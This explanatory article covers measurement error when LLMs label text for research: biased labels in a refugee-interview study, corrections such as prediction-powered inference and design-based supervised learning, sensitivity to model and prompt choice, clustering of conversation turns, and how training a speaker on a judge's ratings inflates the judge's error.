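In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) found unequal errors in a study of people. They used 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and local residents about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews, one question and answer at a time. Ashwin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 2 to apply 19 of the same codes to machine translations of the interviews, with definitions and worked examples in the prompts.

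GPT-3.5 Turbo was the best of the three models, with 91% accuracy, but its average F1 was only 0.41 because most codes were rare. All three models applied most codes too often and overused some codes much more than others. Secular aspirations (such as living with dignity) were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as common in GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

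The researchers then tested whether the models' errors were related to characteristics of the speaker, such as refugee status, education or the sex of their child, and found that for many of the codes they were. In the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low ambitions for their child's education more often than hosts did, but in GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels they did so less often, though not significantly. GPT-3.5 Turbo also labelled parents as having low ambitions significantly more often when their eldest child was a boy, a difference that the sociologists' labels didn't support.

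Ashwin and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the sociologists' labels. The classifiers had an average F1 of 0.54, and their errors were related to the speakers' characteristics for only one of the 19 codes, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Ashwin and colleagues conclude that researchers who need human labels anyway should probably use them to train such a classifier, and they reach the same conclusion in the version published in 2025. According to Pita, the later work tested four models and found errors related to the speakers' characteristics in ten of the 19 codes.

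These models are far behind those of late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to a current judge's. But with any judge, overall accuracy can't show whether errors are spread evenly across groups. A researcher can check this by comparing the judge's false-alarm and miss rates between groups in the human-labelled sample. For the simulated clients, people would need to label enough utterances from each group to detect a difference in specificity like the one between 0.95 and 0.85.

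### Using the human labels to correct every estimate

Training a classifier isn't the only way to use those labels. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the judge and uses a random sample of human labels to measure how far off it is. In its basic form:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all utterances + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

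Suppose a judge finds doubt in 28% of 10,000 utterances. People label a random 500 of them and find doubt in 21%, while the judge finds it in 29% of the same 500. The judge's rate is eight percentage points too high on the sample, so subtracting eight points from 28% gives a corrected rate of 20%.

Because the sample is random, the average difference between human and judge ratings is expected to be the same in the sample as in the full data. This holds whatever causes the judge's errors, so the researcher doesn't need to assume that error rates from other data apply. However, the human labels have to come from the data under study. Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased when the true rate differs between the labelled data and the new data, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. To compare two groups, the researcher needs a random human-labelled sample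 from each.

The basic form can waste effort, though. With a judge like the one for group B, its result would be no more precise than the 500 human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all utterances − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

The basic form sets λ to 1. In this example, the best value is about 0.5, which gives 21% + 0.5 × (28% − 29%) = 20.5%. This estimate is about as precise as one from more than 700 human labels. If the judge is useless, λ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for yes-or-no ratings.

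The guarantee holds only on average and in large samples. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put the first model ahead but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points, when the true lead was 4.8. Three of the four intervals excluded the true value. The four results used overlapping data, so one unlucky sample may explain them all, but they are a reason to be wary of relying on the method when the judge is very poor.

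Design-based supervised learning, from Egami and colleagues, applies the same idea to regressions and other analyses that need a value for each utterance. In its simplest form, it replaces each of the judge's ratings with an adjusted one:

adjusted rating = judge's rating + (human rating − judge's rating) / probability of being sampled

The second part applies only to utterances that people labelled. Suppose each utterance had a 5% chance of being selected for labelling. If the judge rated an utterance no (0) and a person rated it yes (1), the adjusted rating is 0 + 1/0.05 = 20. If the judge rated it yes and the person rated it no, the adjusted rating is 1 − 1/0.05 = −19. These values are meaningless individually, but each labelled utterance represents 20 utterances, so on average the corrections cancel the judge's errors across the whole dataset. The selection probabilities can differ between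 utterances, as long as they are all known and above zero. For example, a researcher could have people label a larger share of the utterances that the judge rated no.

The method is designed to produce regression coefficients that match, on average in large samples, those the researcher would get if people had labelled everything. So if the human raters also mistake gloom for doubt, both methods will reproduce that mistake.

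### When the choice of judge changes the finding

Even without any correction, a researcher has to choose a model, a prompt and settings, and the choice can change the result. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of published work, found that these choices varied widely and often seemed arbitrary. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), Yin, Vu and Persico had three leading models use the same scoring rules to rate the same work tasks for exposure to AI. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. In one analysis of US counties, the estimated effect was significantly negative with one model's ratings and positive but not significant with another's.

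*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusions. It repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 models, collecting 13 million labels. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's, and compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported. The conclusions differed for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and 50% with the smallest. In most of these cases, the model's labels missed an effect that the human labels showed.

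The risk of a wrong conclusion was greatest for borderline results, reaching almost 70% when the p-value was close to 0.05. The 31% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a hypothesis with p = 0.04 under human labels and p = 0.06 under the model's counts as a wrong conclusion even though the two estimates may be almost identical. Human labels also contain errors. But Baumann and colleagues found that even when a model's labels correctly showed a significant effect, they often misstated its size.

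Choosing a prompt carefully made little difference to the average risk of a wrong conclusion, but trying several prompts made it easy to get a preferred answer. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, some combination of the tested models and prompts produced a significant result. For 68.3% of the real effects, some combination produced a significant effect in the wrong direction. A reader who sees only the final prompt can't tell whether the researcher tried one prompt or twenty, so it makes sense to choose the model and prompt before looking at the results, and to report what happens with a few reasonable alternatives. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) treats the variation between alternatives as part of the uncertainty in an estimated rate, and varies the model, the structure of the task and the number of items per prompt.

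Two correction methods, design-based supervised learning and a similar one, reduced false positives to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. This seems to be mostly because a few hundred human labels often can't confirm a small effect, and uncorrected ratings only appear to confirm it. With just 100 human labels and no model, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction.

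Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, question whether human labels should be the standard. They and 13 language models independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. In the seven studies where the three researchers agreed most, their agreement (alpha) was 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. The models disagreed with one another much more on texts that the human labellers disagreed about. When the researchers clarified one vague codebook, agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too.

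The comparison may make the models look better than they are, since the three people had no training or practice round. Similar agreement also doesn't show that a finding would hold with a different rater, because a model can match people as often as they match each other and still make most of its errors in one group. But the study raises a problem for the corrections above, which assume that every utterance has a correct label.

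Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range when some utterances are ambiguous. The lower limit counts every ambiguous utterance as a no, and the upper limit counts every one as a yes. Suppose 15% of the utterances in one group clearly express doubt and 10% are ambiguous, so the rate is between 15% and 25%. In a second group, 20% clearly express doubt and 10% are ambiguous, so the rate is between 20% and 30%. The second group's rate could then be anywhere from 5 points lower to 15 points higher than the first's. The extremes occur only if every ambiguous utterance in one group expresses doubt and none in the other does, which is unlikely if the ambiguous utterances are similar in both groups. The wide range is more realistic if one group's ambiguous utterances are ironic and the other's are merely brief.

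### Two thousand turns are not two thousand observations

Most of the calculations so far treat utterances as independent, but turns from the same conversation tend to be alike. The formula for judges with correlated errors works here too. In this case ρ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if turns from one conversation are no more alike than turns from different ones and 1 if they are identical. With k conversations of m turns each, the effective number of independent turns is:

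km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 50 conversations of 40 turns and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 2,000/(1 + 39 × 0.1) = 2,000/4.9 ≈ 408. If the judge finds doubt in 30% of the turns, the 95% interval is about ±4.4 points, compared with ±2.0 for 2,000 independent turns.

Treating turns from the same conversation as independent makes chance differences look like findings. Suppose a researcher gives 50 conversations one instruction and 50 another, and the instructions have no effect. A test that treats all 4,000 turns as independent will report a significant difference about 38% of the time instead of the expected 5%, even if the judge makes no errors.

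Adding conversations raises the effective sample size more than lengthening them does. Doubling the number of conversations doubles it from 408 to 816, while doubling their length to 80 turns raises it only to 449, and no length can raise it above 500. Test cases can also overlap. *INSTRUCT-FD* pairs some conversations with several instructions, so its 912 test cases come from 696 conversations, and it tests all six systems on the same cases.

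### When the rating becomes a reward

Validation describes the judge's errors on a particular set of utterances. If researchers then use the judge's ratings to train the speaker, as Abdulhai and colleagues did, the speaker's utterances shift towards whatever the judge rates highly.

Suppose that before training, 200 of a client's 1,000 replies express doubt. Another 10 are complaints such as "I'm just so tired of lying awake," which the judge wrongly marks as doubt. The judge makes no other errors, so its specificity is 790/800 ≈ 0.99, and a validation sample of 200 replies would contain about two of these complaints. Training rewards complaints as much as real doubt. After training, 200 replies still express doubt, but the number of complaints has risen from 10 to 600.

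The judge now marks 80% of replies as showing doubt, although the true rate is still 20%. Its specificity has fallen to 200/800 = 0.25. Correcting the 80% with the old error rates still gives about 80%, because those rates apply to a client who seldom complained.

Selecting replies by the judge's ratings can cause a milder version of the same problem, even without training. Suppose a program generates up to ten candidate replies and uses the first one that the judge marks as doubtful. If none of the client's candidate replies expresses doubt, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly marked as doubtful, the program will use a wrongly marked reply about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Choosing the speaker's prompt by its score from the judge also favours prompts that produce replies the judge wrongly accepts.

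People therefore need to label a new random sample of replies from the trained speaker. If these are mixed with replies from the untrained speaker and the labelers don't know which are which, researchers can estimate the judge's error rates for both speakers. Prediction-powered inference can then correct the rate measured for each speaker separately. Checking with a second judge that played no part in the training takes less work, but that judge may share the first one's errors. Each further round of training can change the replies again, so labels from one round may not be valid for the next.
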